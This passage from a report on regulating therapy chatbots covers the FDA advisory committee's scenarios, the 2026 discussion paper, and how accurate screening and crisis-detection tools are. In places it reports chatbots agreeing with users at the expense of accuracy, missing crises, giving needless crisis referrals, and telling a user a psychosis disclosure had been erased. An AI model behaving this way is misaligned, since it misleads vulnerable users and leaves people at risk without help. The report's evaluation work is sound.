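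The committee wanted trials to use a stronger comparison than a waiting list and to measure daily functioning as well as PHQ-9 scores. Developers would have to report how often the software failed to flag a safety problem. They would test the chatbot under clinicians' oversight before testing it with less oversight.

Members also wanted trials to exclude as few people as possible, so that participants would resemble the patients doctors treat. This is difficult for acute cases. Researchers could justify admitting suicidal patients only with close human supervision, which would make the results a poorer guide to how patients would fare alone at home.

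### Over-the-counter use

If the chatbot were sold over the counter to people who already have a diagnosis, its intended users would stay the same, but its actual users would probably change because, without a prescriber, nobody would check who was buying it. Someone could rely on a diagnosis from ten years ago or give the app to a friend. The committee therefore wanted reliable verification of the diagnosis, identity controls and safeguards against use by other people.

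The committee would consider this version only for mild depression. Neither of the FDA's two summaries defines "mild" or names a questionnaire for measuring it. The evidence from stepped care does not suggest that mildly depressed people benefit more from simple software, so the restriction makes most sense as a substitute for supervision, since it is safer to start with less ill people when nobody is monitoring them.

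It would be an imperfect substitute, as the two invented patients from the first section show. The accountant with severe but stable depression could not buy the chatbot, even though her doctor sees her every two weeks. The young man who has stopped his bipolar medication scores in the mild range, so only the check on his diagnosis would keep him out.

The committee also wanted long-term safety data and evidence as strong as that for supervised use. It suggested that trials might have to show that the chatbot does as well alone as with human involvement. A trial comparing symptoms would be manageable. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 5.5 points, about 210 people per group would give an 80% chance of ruling out a disadvantage of 1.5 points.

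Safety would be much harder to establish. If 2% of supervised users have a serious event, ruling out a rate above 3% among unsupervised users would take about 3,100 people per group, six times the total enrollment of the Kai trial. Both calculations assume that the two versions are equally good.

### Diagnosis by the chatbot itself

The next version would diagnose depression as well as treat it, with no clinician involved. The population would also change, because users would have symptoms but no diagnosis. Committee members considered this much riskier because a diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, which they thought AI systems could not yet do reliably. They wanted extensive randomized trials, close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, validated ways to rule out other conditions, and a mechanism to stop treatment or escalate when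 the software's output is uncertain.

Microsoft's results on simulated cases suggest that software has become very good at difficult diagnoses since the committee assessed AI's abilities in 2025. But a simulated patient provides whatever information the software asks for, while a real user might never mention a manic episode because they remember it as a very happy time.

The committee saw the highest risk in a chatbot that diagnoses and treats several conditions related to sadness. Each added condition makes diagnosis more complex and gives the software more chances to miss a second illness. Members also feared that underserved communities would get chatbots while others got human care. They wanted several layers of assessment, validated biomarkers that combine different kinds of data, and long-term research before anyone tried such a chatbot.

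This version could be safer than the depression-only one in one respect. If it covered bipolar disorder, it would have to ask about mania, while a chatbot that checks only for depression might treat a bipolar user for the wrong illness. Most of the added danger comes from treating more conditions without supervision. A chatbot that assessed people broadly, treated only mild depression and referred everyone else to a clinician would avoid much of that danger.

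### Use by children and adolescents

The last scenario is the same as the earlier prescription chatbot scenario, except that the users are 21 or younger. This cut-off would count most American undergraduates as pediatric. The committee judged the risk substantially greater than for adults because of young people's developing brains, their varying maturity, their relationships with caregivers and the known harms of heavy screen use.

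Committee members wanted large controlled trials run by specialists, and a product designed separately for each age group. They also asked for strict limits on use, continuous oversight by clinicians and special training for prescribers. They were strongly uncomfortable with any future over-the-counter or autonomous use by young people. Michael Abrams of the advocacy group Public Citizen told the committee that children should not use autonomous therapy tools until developers had proved them safe and effective in adults.

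The committee saw a benefit for young people who cannot see a therapist because of stigma or their parents' resistance, but its safeguards would make that benefit hard to obtain. A 15-year-old whose parents oppose therapy would have trouble getting a prescription, and the committee also wanted developers to educate the family about the chatbot.

### The dispute over diagnosis and severity

Nicholas Jacobson of the Therabot team warned the committee against rigid rules that tie a tool to one diagnosis or make it available only on prescription. He argued that regulation should account for patients with several conditions, rapid changes in models, and the many people who already use unregulated chatbots. A chatbot authorized only for depression would have to turn away many people like those in the Therabot trial, or try to discuss their depression without discussing their anxiety.

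Jacobson has an interest in the outcome, since such rules would apply to his own chatbot. But Patricia Arean, a former division director at the National Institute of Mental Health, also told the committee that later-stage trials should include people with several conditions, because they resemble real patients.

Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, opposed over-the-counter devices for major depression altogether. She argued that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, and that people who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed warnings. The FDA's hypothetical patient keeps refusing therapy and so belongs to this second group. Zuckerman also wanted the agency to require randomized trials and to stop clearing such tools based on equivalence to an older device.

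The Rejoyn trial gives Zuckerman some support, since about 3% of the app's users developed clinically important suicidal thoughts or behavior despite the screening. Most of those participants were more than mildly depressed, so the rate among people with mild depression is probably lower. Even at a tenth of the trial's rate, a product with a million users would have more than 3,000 such cases in six weeks, whether or not the chatbot caused any of them.

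Jacobson and Zuckerman reached opposite conclusions about access, but both gave reasons to think that one check at the start is not enough. For moderate or severe depression, Zuckerman's position is easier to defend, because a prescription at least gives a clinician a reason to follow the patient. The case for requiring a prescription is weaker for mild depression, especially if the realistic alternative is an untested general-purpose chatbot.

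Speakers at the meeting also disagreed about warnings. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes the wellness chatbot Ash, argued that such products are low risk and that existing FDA guidance is sufficient. He said Ash repeatedly tells users that it cannot diagnose them and that they should combine it with professional care. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association noted that people often ignore frequent alerts. Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone cannot overcome people's tendency to trust automated advice, so regulators may need to limit what these systems do.

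### The August 2026 discussion paper

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions about generative AI in medical devices of all kinds. The agency says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not change policy. The paper does not address whether the FDA has the legal authority to adopt the ideas in it.

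The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA did not settle which software functions count as devices, or how its new risk levels relate to the three US device classes. A company that sells a chatbot for stress therefore knows no more than before about whether the product needs authorization.

The paper proposes judging risk on two axes. One is what the software does, which Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, divides into four levels:

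- giving non-directive information
- giving information that directs an action
- taking action under a clinician's supervision
- acting fully autonomously

The other axis is the consequence of relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, describes the agency's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy is low risk, while advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency room is high risk, even though both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

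According to the FDA, adding "talk to your doctor" does not make advice less directive. It says software for patients may rank higher on the consequences axis because patients are less able than clinicians to catch a mistake. FDA reviewers would also consider how a long conversation might realistically develop. For example, a chat that begins with facts about sleep could end, forty messages later, with advice to stop taking a medication.

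### Where the committee's scenarios fall on the two axes

The committee met nine months before the paper appeared and did not use the paper's axes. The placements below are the author's, not the FDA's or the committee's.

| Scenario | What the chatbot does | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription, adults | Acts under supervision if the prescriber follows the patient; otherwise acts autonomously | High |
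| Over the counter, mild depression only | Acts autonomously | Moderate |
| Over the counter, any severity | Acts autonomously | Severe |
| Autonomous diagnosis and treatment of depression | Acts autonomously | Severe |
| Autonomous care for several conditions | Acts autonomously | Severe |
| Prescription, age 21 and under | Acts under supervision, on the same condition as for adults | Severe |

These placements treat a therapeutic conversation as an action. If the FDA instead accepted the argument that a chatbot only informs its users, an over-the-counter chatbot would drop from the highest level of activity to the second lowest.

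Removing the prescriber moves a product up the activity axis, while restricting it to mild depression moves it down the consequence axis. This restriction can therefore offset some of the risk of unsupervised use, but the chatbot remains just as autonomous. The restriction also works only if users actually have mild depression and don't get worse.

The grid puts both autonomous diagnosis scenarios at the maximum on each axis, although the committee ranked them differently. Neither axis measures how many conditions a product covers, so a regulator using the grid would need to consider the breadth of the population separately.

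### Testing chatbots as clinicians are tested

At the 2025 meeting, Arean proposed overseeing chatbots the way health systems credential clinicians. Regulators would assess the development team and review transcripts or simulated conversations. Professional organizations might issue licenses, and monitoring would continue after release. Andrew Trister of the health technology company Verily suggested a common scale of autonomy based on the six levels used for self-driving cars. The committee agreed that a shared scale would be an important first step.

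The FDA's paper adapts this approach to device law and cites several credentialing proposals, including the license that Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel described. The reasoning is that nobody can test a doctor on every possible patient, so examiners test a range of skills and supervisors then watch the doctor at work. Similarly, nobody can test a chatbot on every message it might receive. The FDA would test the finished product as users encounter it, not just the underlying model.

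The first stage would be benchmarking, which means running many tests without real patients. Innolitics lists ten elements, three of which come closest to population limits.

The escalation test measures how soon a chatbot detects danger as a conversation develops, and whether it wrongly reassures people. A simulated user might mention poor sleep, then hopelessness, then a supply of pills. A chatbot would fail if it kept offering breathing exercises, or if it sent every sad user to the emergency room.

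A second test checks whether the chatbot stays within its scope under pressure, such as emotional manipulation or a gradual change of subject. Of the three tests, this one comes closest to enforcing an indication. A chatbot for mild depression should refuse to adjust a user's lithium dose, even if the user pleads. But refusing too much also counts as failure, so the chatbot should not end the conversation just because a user mentions that her brother takes lithium.

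Subgroup testing checks whether a product performs consistently across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels. Innolitics' list of subgroups omits severity and comorbidity, which matter most for deciding whom a therapy chatbot should serve. A product could perform equally well for young and old users but poorly for people with both depression and PTSD. Reporting results by severity and comorbidity would give regulators direct evidence for or against a population limit, with little extra effort.

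The second stage, clinical confirmation, could involve any of five methods:

- testing the software on real patients' past inputs
- running it in the background without showing anyone its answers
- having actors play patients
- asking clinicians to judge its handling of real cases
- running a prospective study, which might be a randomized trial

Background testing suits diagnosis better than therapy. A patient's second message depends on the chatbot's first reply, so researchers can't learn how a therapeutic conversation would go if the patient never sees the replies. Actors can talk to the chatbot instead and portray a crisis without endangering anyone, but finding out whether the treatment relieves depression would still require a study with patients.

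Exams may also be a less reliable test of software than of doctors. Anthony Becker, a military psychiatrist, told the committee that language models had outperformed physicians on licensing exams but tended to agree with users at the expense of accuracy and expressed high confidence about unanswerable questions. A doctor who passes the exams has usually learned other things, such as when to doubt a patient's account, but an examiner cannot assume this of a chatbot. Long simulated conversations are therefore more useful evidence than a high exam score.

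Lenz, a device regulation specialist, thinks the FDA may have renamed two familiar tasks, checking that a product meets its specifications and checking that it meets users' needs. She also argues that developers must define a product's requirements before they can set acceptance criteria, and that the paper doesn't explain how to do this for software with varied outputs. For a therapy chatbot, the requirements would have to include the population served. A tester can't decide whether a reply to someone hearing voices is within scope until the maker has specified whether the product serves people with psychosis.

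### Testing less before release and more afterwards

The FDA also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Makers might repeat the benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Repeating the tests could catch problems caused by later software changes, such as the one made to Tessa.

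Monitoring can detect harms too rare for a trial to find, but only after they have happened. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in 500. Clinicians who read the full records of 1,000 randomly chosen users would have about an 86% chance of finding at least one case. If the product had 100,000 users, it would already have harmed about 200 of them. Such a review would also be impossible if the company could not read users' messages, as the researchers in the Swedish social anxiety trial could not.

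Abrams objected to this kind of exchange at the 2025 meeting. He warned that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and that companies might use an authorization to defend themselves when users are harmed. Zuckerman doubted that an understaffed agency could monitor products that keep changing. Lenz notes that the FDA has offered a similar exchange for other devices but has been reluctant to use it. The exchange would be easier to justify for a prescription chatbot than for one sold over the counter, because a prescriber might notice a problem before a reviewer reached that patient's record.

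### The comments and what the FDA has done since

The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. The comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) gives the view of a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers. The Chamber supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing products on them. It wants the axes to guide risk management and evidence without creating new device classes. It also warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories.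 For example, a company could add "mild" to a therapy chatbot's label without changing the product.

The Chamber also opposes treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It contrasts a tool that gathers information for a later appointment with one that recommends an immediate change in medication. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't help the maker of an over-the-counter therapy chatbot. The Chamber would judge risk partly by whether a qualified person reviews the output before anyone acts on it, and no qualified person reviews what an over-the-counter chatbot tells a patient.

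The Chamber prefers testing specific tasks to making a general finding of "competency", which might suggest that a system has human-like abilities. Task-specific tests would fit population limits well, because a finding that a chatbot can deliver CBT exercises to adults with mild depression is easier to turn into an indication than a finding that it is a competent therapist. Legal experts in Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* question whether the FDA has authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. In the United States, states license doctors, so a federal test modeled on licensing could make it unclear which regulator is responsible.

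Provider groups focused on liability and asked the FDA to make developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Jacobson had likewise told the committee that developers should bear most of the responsibility when a tool directly causes harm. Making developers responsible affects the prescription model, because the committee relied on prescribers to examine patients and follow their progress. Clinicians can reasonably refuse responsibility for an unsafe reply they never saw, but someone still has to be responsible for choosing suitable patients.

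Since the committee met, the FDA has authorized at least one narrow use of a language model. In December 2025 it cleared UpDoc, which works under a clinician's supervision. Innolitics describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol, so the language model talks to the patient but does not make the medical decisions. A therapy chatbot could use the same design to present set exercises, but the design would not work well for open-ended conversation.

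Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) describes a pilot that lets makers offer generative AI devices to patients before authorization and prove their safety later. Moen's *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (2026), a status page from an app maker, reports no generative AI product for a mental health condition among the 1,614 authorizations the FDA had listed as of September 29, 2026.

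A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the discussion paper would inform future guidance. Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. After a similar 2019 paper on AI devices, key guidance took several years, and the FDA meanwhile set policy through decisions on individual products. If that happens again, the first company to win authorization for a generative therapy chatbot may do more than the committee or the paper to determine which patients such products can serve.

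## Can a tool tell when a user falls outside its population?

Existing checks catch some of the people a tool should not serve, and they work much better inside a clinic than on the open internet. People who come to a clinic are often ill, want an assessment, and have a clinician who reads their answers. Users of a general-purpose chatbot are mostly well, can lie about their age or symptoms, and may get worse months after signing up. Even a check that was equally accurate in both places could be correct for 96% of the people it flags in the clinic but only 12% of those it flags on the chatbot.

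Sensitivity and specificity measure the check's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of people outside the tool's population whom the check flags, and the people it misses are false negatives. Specificity is the share of people inside the population whom it does not flag. Changing how much evidence a flag requires usually raises one and lowers the other.

### Questionnaires at the start

The ninth item of the PHQ-9 asks how often, over the past two weeks, a person has thought about being better off dead or about hurting themselves. In 2013, Gregory Simon and colleagues reported on more than 84,000 outpatients of a US health system who filled in the questionnaire. About 0.4% of those who answered "not at all" attempted suicide within a year, compared with 4% of those who answered "nearly every day".

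A tenfold difference makes the item useful, but it would be a poor gate by itself. About 96% of the people who gave the most worrying answer made no attempt. Many attempts also come from people who gave the most reassuring answer, because far more people give that answer. If 8,500 patients answered "not at all" and 300 answered "nearly every day", these rates would mean 34 attempts in the first group and 12 in the second.

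The item measures how often the thoughts occur, not how dangerous they are. Structured scales assess danger more directly. The best known, the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, covers a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, a method, intent to act, a worked-out plan, and any past attempt or preparation. A company could use it to exclude people who have a plan while admitting those with passing thoughts, much as NHS Talking Therapies does. The result would still depend on what people chose to disclose that day.

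Someone also has to act on the answers. According to FDA, Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute told the November 2025 advisory committee that patients in the studies she had reviewed typically completed the PHQ-9 digitally and by themselves. If an app only stores the answer to the ninth question, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, it does nothing about the risk it has detected.

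### Do people answer honestly?

People have a reason to lie when an honest answer would shut them out. The closest evidence comes from medical research, where exclusion criteria work much like a population limit. Eric Devine and colleagues (2013) questioned 100 people who had joined at least two studies in the past year, and three quarters admitted having hidden health information at some time to avoid exclusion. Experienced research subjects often want the payment, so the share among app users may well be lower. But lying to an app is easier, because nobody examines the user and a refused user can often try again with a new account.

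Users can invent an age just as easily. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment by a US children's advocacy group, describes tests on accounts with stated ages from 13 to 19. ChatGPT never asked the testers to verify these ages.

Some people tell software things they would not tell a clinician. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and later died. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows that a chatbot company may hold information that would have changed a clinician's assessment. Users might become less candid if they learned that disclosing suicidal thoughts would lock their account.

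### Limbic Access and other AI intake tools

Patients have less reason to hide things when a worrying answer brings help sooner, as it does with Limbic Access, a chatbot that people use to refer themselves for therapy on the websites of NHS Talking Therapies services. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, an observational study, explains that the chatbot collects eligibility details, PHQ-9 and GAD-7 scores, a measure of daily functioning and answers to further screening questions. Services don't normally have these scores at referral.

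*AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness* describes a chatbot that uses machine learning to estimate the patient's most likely diagnoses and guide its questions. It then sends the clinical team a report that includes the patient's risk level. If a patient indicates suicidal intent, the chatbot immediately directs them to emergency services and sends the service a crisis alert.

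Patients who used Limbic Access had shorter waits for assessment and treatment, were less likely to drop out, and were more likely to recover than those who took the traditional route, according to *A Scoping Review of AI-Driven Digital Interventions in Mental Health Care*. One Mind's *Limbic* (2026) reports that the company's AI has supported more than 600,000 patients.

These results are good evidence that AI can help a clinic sort patients, but weaker evidence that it could sort them alone. The study was observational, so patients who chose to use a chatbot may have differed from the rest, and some of its authors developed and sell the product. A clinician who has the scores before an assessment can work faster and ask better questions even if the tool's risk ratings are mediocre. Shorter waits and higher recovery rates are therefore a poor measure of how many suicidal patients the chatbot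 misses.

A smaller project suggests how often AI triage underestimates what people need. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence and Online Psychotherapy Initiative to Improve Access* describes a program in a psychiatric clinic that reserved psychiatrists for severe or unclear cases and directed mild and moderate ones to online psychotherapy. Seven of the 29 patients in the lowest level later needed a psychiatrist, as did 22 of the 50 in the next level. The program ranked the two groups correctly, but overall 37% of these patients needed a psychiatrist after it had judged them able to start without one, which is a high proportion. The clinic could correct these errors because its psychiatrists saw such patients within 11 weeks.

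The program also flagged all three patients whom the clinical team considered high-risk. Three patients are too few to show how reliably it does this, because a program that caught only 37% of such patients would still catch all three about one time in 20.

Accuracy differs so much between products that a good result for one is weak evidence about another. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* compares tests of how well apps, models and laypeople judge the urgency of a medical problem. The accuracy of individual symptom apps ranged from 11.5% to 90%. Language models, all now old, scored between about 58% and 76%, and the averages for laypeople ranged from 47% to 62%. A regulator would therefore need to test each intake tool separately.

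### Proof of age or diagnosis

A company can estimate users' ages from their behavior instead of trusting the ages they enter. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically gives the teen version to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. The software uses signals such as account age, hours of use and topics discussed. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* warns adults that their accounts may later move to the teen version if the prediction changes. They can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking service, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*.

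The Decoder, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the system mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million users under 18 each week would get adult access. The system also mistakes adults for minors, and TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes frustrated adults who saw the age-verification selfie as an invasion of privacy. If the system misjudged 1% of 900 million adults, 9 million would have to verify their age or accept the version for teenagers.

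Common Sense Media's testers got worse results. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds, writing as young adolescents about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. Some said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. A week on new accounts may not give the software enough data, so the test doesn't establish how it treats a real teenager who has used ChatGPT for a year. But the test does expose a design flaw, because telling the chatbot the user's age, the one fact the age check needed, had no effect on the account.

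The FDA's committee wanted proof of diagnosis for over-the-counter chatbots. A company could ask for a doctor's letter or, with permission, look at the user's health record. Either would stop someone from inventing a diagnosis, but both describe the past. Suppose the first doctor who saw the hypothetical young man with bipolar disorder diagnosed depression, years before his first manic episode. He could use a genuine letter to get into a depression chatbot that should refuse him. The accountant with severe depression could also prove her diagnosis, but the company still would not know whether she was in danger that week.

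### Reading the conversation

A classifier is software that sorts text into categories, such as messages that suggest suicidal intent and messages that do not. Once a user starts typing, it can check for signs that they fall outside the tool's population. The user doesn't have to fill out a form, and the classifier can respond within seconds. It can also detect signs that no entry check could, such as messages that arrive all night and make less and less sense.

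OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in the company's own tests on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, a new version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply 91% of the time, up from the previous version's 77%. In difficult conversations about other mental health problems, including psychosis and mania, the score rose from 27% to 92%. These figures measure how well the model replied, not what share of suicidal users a classifier would find. The right reply can also be a matter of opinion, since clinicians who graded ChatGPT's responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

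Common Sense Media's 2026 results are less favorable. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists picked 201 prompts that called for a crisis referral. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds, before and after the teen version launched.

| Share of the 201 replies that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teen to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
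| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teen to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT offered no hotline, professional or medical resource in about a quarter of the cases that warranted one. It did best on suicide and self-harm, where 88% of replies included some resource both before and after the launch. The share naming a hotline fell from 64% to 32% for psychosis and from 25% to zero for mania. The drop for mania is less concerning than it looks, because a hotline is not always the best referral for someone who is manic and feels wonderful. OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings did not necessarily cause these declines.

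ChatGPT also made unnecessary referrals. None of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave one in response to 27 of them. Lowering the threshold for referral would not fix the product, because it was already giving crisis resources to users who didn't need them as well as missing real crises.

A clinician who is unsure how much danger someone is in asks another question. Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's replies to the crisis prompts included one, such as whether the teen felt faint. Afterwards, only 13% did. One prompt described a friend who had sent a photo of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. ChatGPT did not ask where the friend was or what she had done, although the urgency depends on both.

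Users can also take back what they have disclosed. One tester described voices, secret messages and three days without sleep, then claimed to have been joking and told ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it recommended talking to an adult. A person with psychosis who becomes frightened of the consequences might make the same request.

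Chatbots designed for mental health are not necessarily better than general-purpose ones at noticing trouble. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* found that therapy apps were often no safer than ChatGPT or Gemini, and rated Wysa an unacceptable risk, though apps that involved licensed professionals did better.

Voice may eventually provide a signal that is harder to fake, though only for users who speak instead of typing. Grace Chang, chief executive of Kintsugi, told the FDA's committee that her company's software screens for depression and anxiety from the sound of a person's speech, and that it had been compared with structured clinical interviews in blinded trials.

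### The same accuracy in two populations

When a condition is rare, even an accurate check produces mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It estimated that about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some overlap between the two groups.

The table applies one hypothetical check, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, to a million chatbot users at OpenAI's rate and to a thousand patients at a clinic where 20% are at risk.

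| | General-purpose chatbot | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People checked | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| At risk | 1,500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,350 | 180 |
| Missed | 150 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 9,985 | 8 |
| Share of flags that are right | 12% | 96% |

The check has the same error rates in both columns. But 998,500 of the chatbot's users are not at risk, and the check wrongly flags 1% of them, or nearly 10,000 people, far more than the 1,350 it correctly finds. For at least half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag no more than about one in 740 of the users who are not at risk, a specificity of nearly 99.9%.

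ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, according to Common Sense Media. If OpenAI's rate from 2025 still held, the imaginary check would miss 150,000 people at risk every week and wrongly flag about 10 million others.

The clinic's figure of 96% is probably too optimistic. Clinic patients who are not suicidal are often very distressed, which makes them harder to distinguish from suicidal patients than a chatbot user asking for a recipe. If specificity in the clinic were 90%, the check would wrongly flag 80 patients, and about 69% of its flags would be right, still nearly six times the figure for the chatbot.

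OpenAI's estimate has the same weakness as any check for something rare. If OpenAI had simply counted the flags from this imaginary check, it would have concluded that 1.1% of users were at risk, more than seven times the true figure. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change its numbers a lot. The 0.15% also leaves out people who never mention their plans to ChatGPT.

### When a user's condition changes

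A user can pass every check at the start of a conversation and fall outside the tool's population within an hour. Their partner may break up with them by text, or they may start drinking. The chatbot's own replies can also make things worse, for example by encouraging a manic user's plans. Other users are at risk from the start but only mention it once they feel comfortable.

Repeated questionnaires, which the NHS uses at every session, detect gradual decline well but sudden decline badly. The PHQ-9 asks about the past two weeks, so someone who became severely depressed three days ago could truthfully answer "several days" to all nine questions and score 9, in the mild band.

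Checking more often creates more false alarms. If a weekly check has 99% specificity and its errors are independent, a user who is never at risk has about a 41% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in a year. Repetition also improves sensitivity less than it would if misses were independent, because someone who hides suicidal thoughts one week will probably hide them the next.

Conversations provide more recent information than questionnaires, but software has to connect what a user says at different points. Asking how many tablets come in a packet may suggest a risk of self-harm if the user spoke of hopelessness an hour earlier, but not if they are simply preparing for a holiday. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards had missed some harmful content, usually because its classifier underestimated the severity, and that it was still working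 to keep safeguards reliable in long conversations.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one remedy. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time in later chats. In suicide and self-harm tests, safe responses improved by 39% across several conversations and by 50% within a single long conversation. OpenAI doesn't give the starting levels, so the 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. Independent testers could settle this with the FDA's proposed escalation test.

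The notes cover only self-harm and harm to others, so they would not help if the invented young man became manic over several nights without threatening anyone. They scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT treat a healthy user as a danger in later conversations.

### Who responds to a flag

Detection helps only if someone responds in time. In the Therabot trial, a classifier screened messages for signs of a crisis, and staff also read every message. Having staff read everything is practical for 106 users but not for a billion.

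*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a system that lets adult users name one other adult, such as a friend or relative, who must accept the invitation. If software detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person, and a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If the reviewers agree that the risk is serious, the contact receives a short message without any details of the chat. This protects the user's privacy fairly well, but it doesn't help people who never sign up, and those with nobody to name may be at the greatest risk.

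Parents can receive similar alerts about a linked teenager's account. Common Sense Media's testers opened more than a dozen new accounts and linked them to parents. Posing as teenagers, they explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for periods from under five minutes to an hour, but no alert arrived. OpenAI responded that accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Only some of the test accounts had been linked that long, which weakens the result. Parents would still want to know about the three-hour gap in alerts.

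ChatGPT's two parent alerts from 450 test prompts are less damning than they sound. The prompts came from one account and covered many conditions. A parent needs only one timely warning, and both alerts arrived within an hour of testing on the relevant topic. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. An earlier round of testing is harder to defend, since one alert came three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after. Some mental health apps for teenagers had a person phone a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

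Speed depends on staffing. The hypothetical check above produces 11,335 flags per million chatbot users each week. At ten minutes per flag, the company needs about 47 full-time reviewers per million users, or 47,000 for a billion, before anyone contacts a person in danger. Companies are unlikely to hire that many and will instead set a much higher threshold, which cuts false alarms but misses more people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to read.

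A therapy app has fewer users, but a larger share of its flags are correct. If it had 100,000 users and 2% were at risk in a given week, the same check would produce 1,800 correct flags and 980 wrong ones. Reviewing them would take about 12 full-time staff, and a 45-minute call to each person correctly flagged would take another 34. The callers would need clinical training, and some would have to work overnight.

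Companies may be tempted to promise human oversight without paying for it. When a committee member raised this at the FDA's meeting, Chase Chick, who runs the app company Gray Sky AI, proposed that regulators require enough licensed professionals for the number of users and hold those professionals accountable if they can't keep up. The staffing requirement is sensible, but holding the professionals accountable could punish a counselor for the company's staffing decision, so the company should carry at least part of that responsibility.

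Human reviewers can also miss people by rejecting correct flags. If reviewers confirm 90% of the correct flags and reject 95% of the wrong ones, about 71% of the remaining flags on the general-purpose chatbot will be correct, up from 12%. But the number of people missed will rise from 150 to 285 per million.

### The harm from flagging too many people

The remaining false alarms can still do harm. A stranger may read someone's most private messages, an adult may have to send in a selfie, or a person who was benefiting from an app may lose access to it. Common Sense Media warns that teenagers who repeatedly see crisis numbers when they ask about ADHD may stop reading them. Reviewers who spend most of their day on false alarms will take longer to reach the real ones.

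Even a correct flag can put someone in danger if it goes to the wrong person. One of Common Sense Media's invented teenagers was a suicidal 14-year-old with an abusive father. She wrote that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. An alert to the linked parent would have correctly reported her suicide risk but might have made her less safe. A trained reviewer who read the conversation could send the case to a crisis service instead, but only if the company had arranged for one to take it.

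## What have regulators done about therapy chatbots?

While the FDA has been asking for advice, US states have passed binding rules. Seven states ban AI therapy in some form, and the two oldest bans, in Illinois and Nevada, apply equally to mild and severe illness. Laws on companion chatbots come closer to limiting whom a chatbot may serve, because they require operators to refer users who seem suicidal for help. The therapy bans have most clearly affected small mental health apps, which have withdrawn or changed their wording. General-purpose chatbots remain open to almost everyone, and several states are now suing the companies behind them.

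### What the state laws restrict

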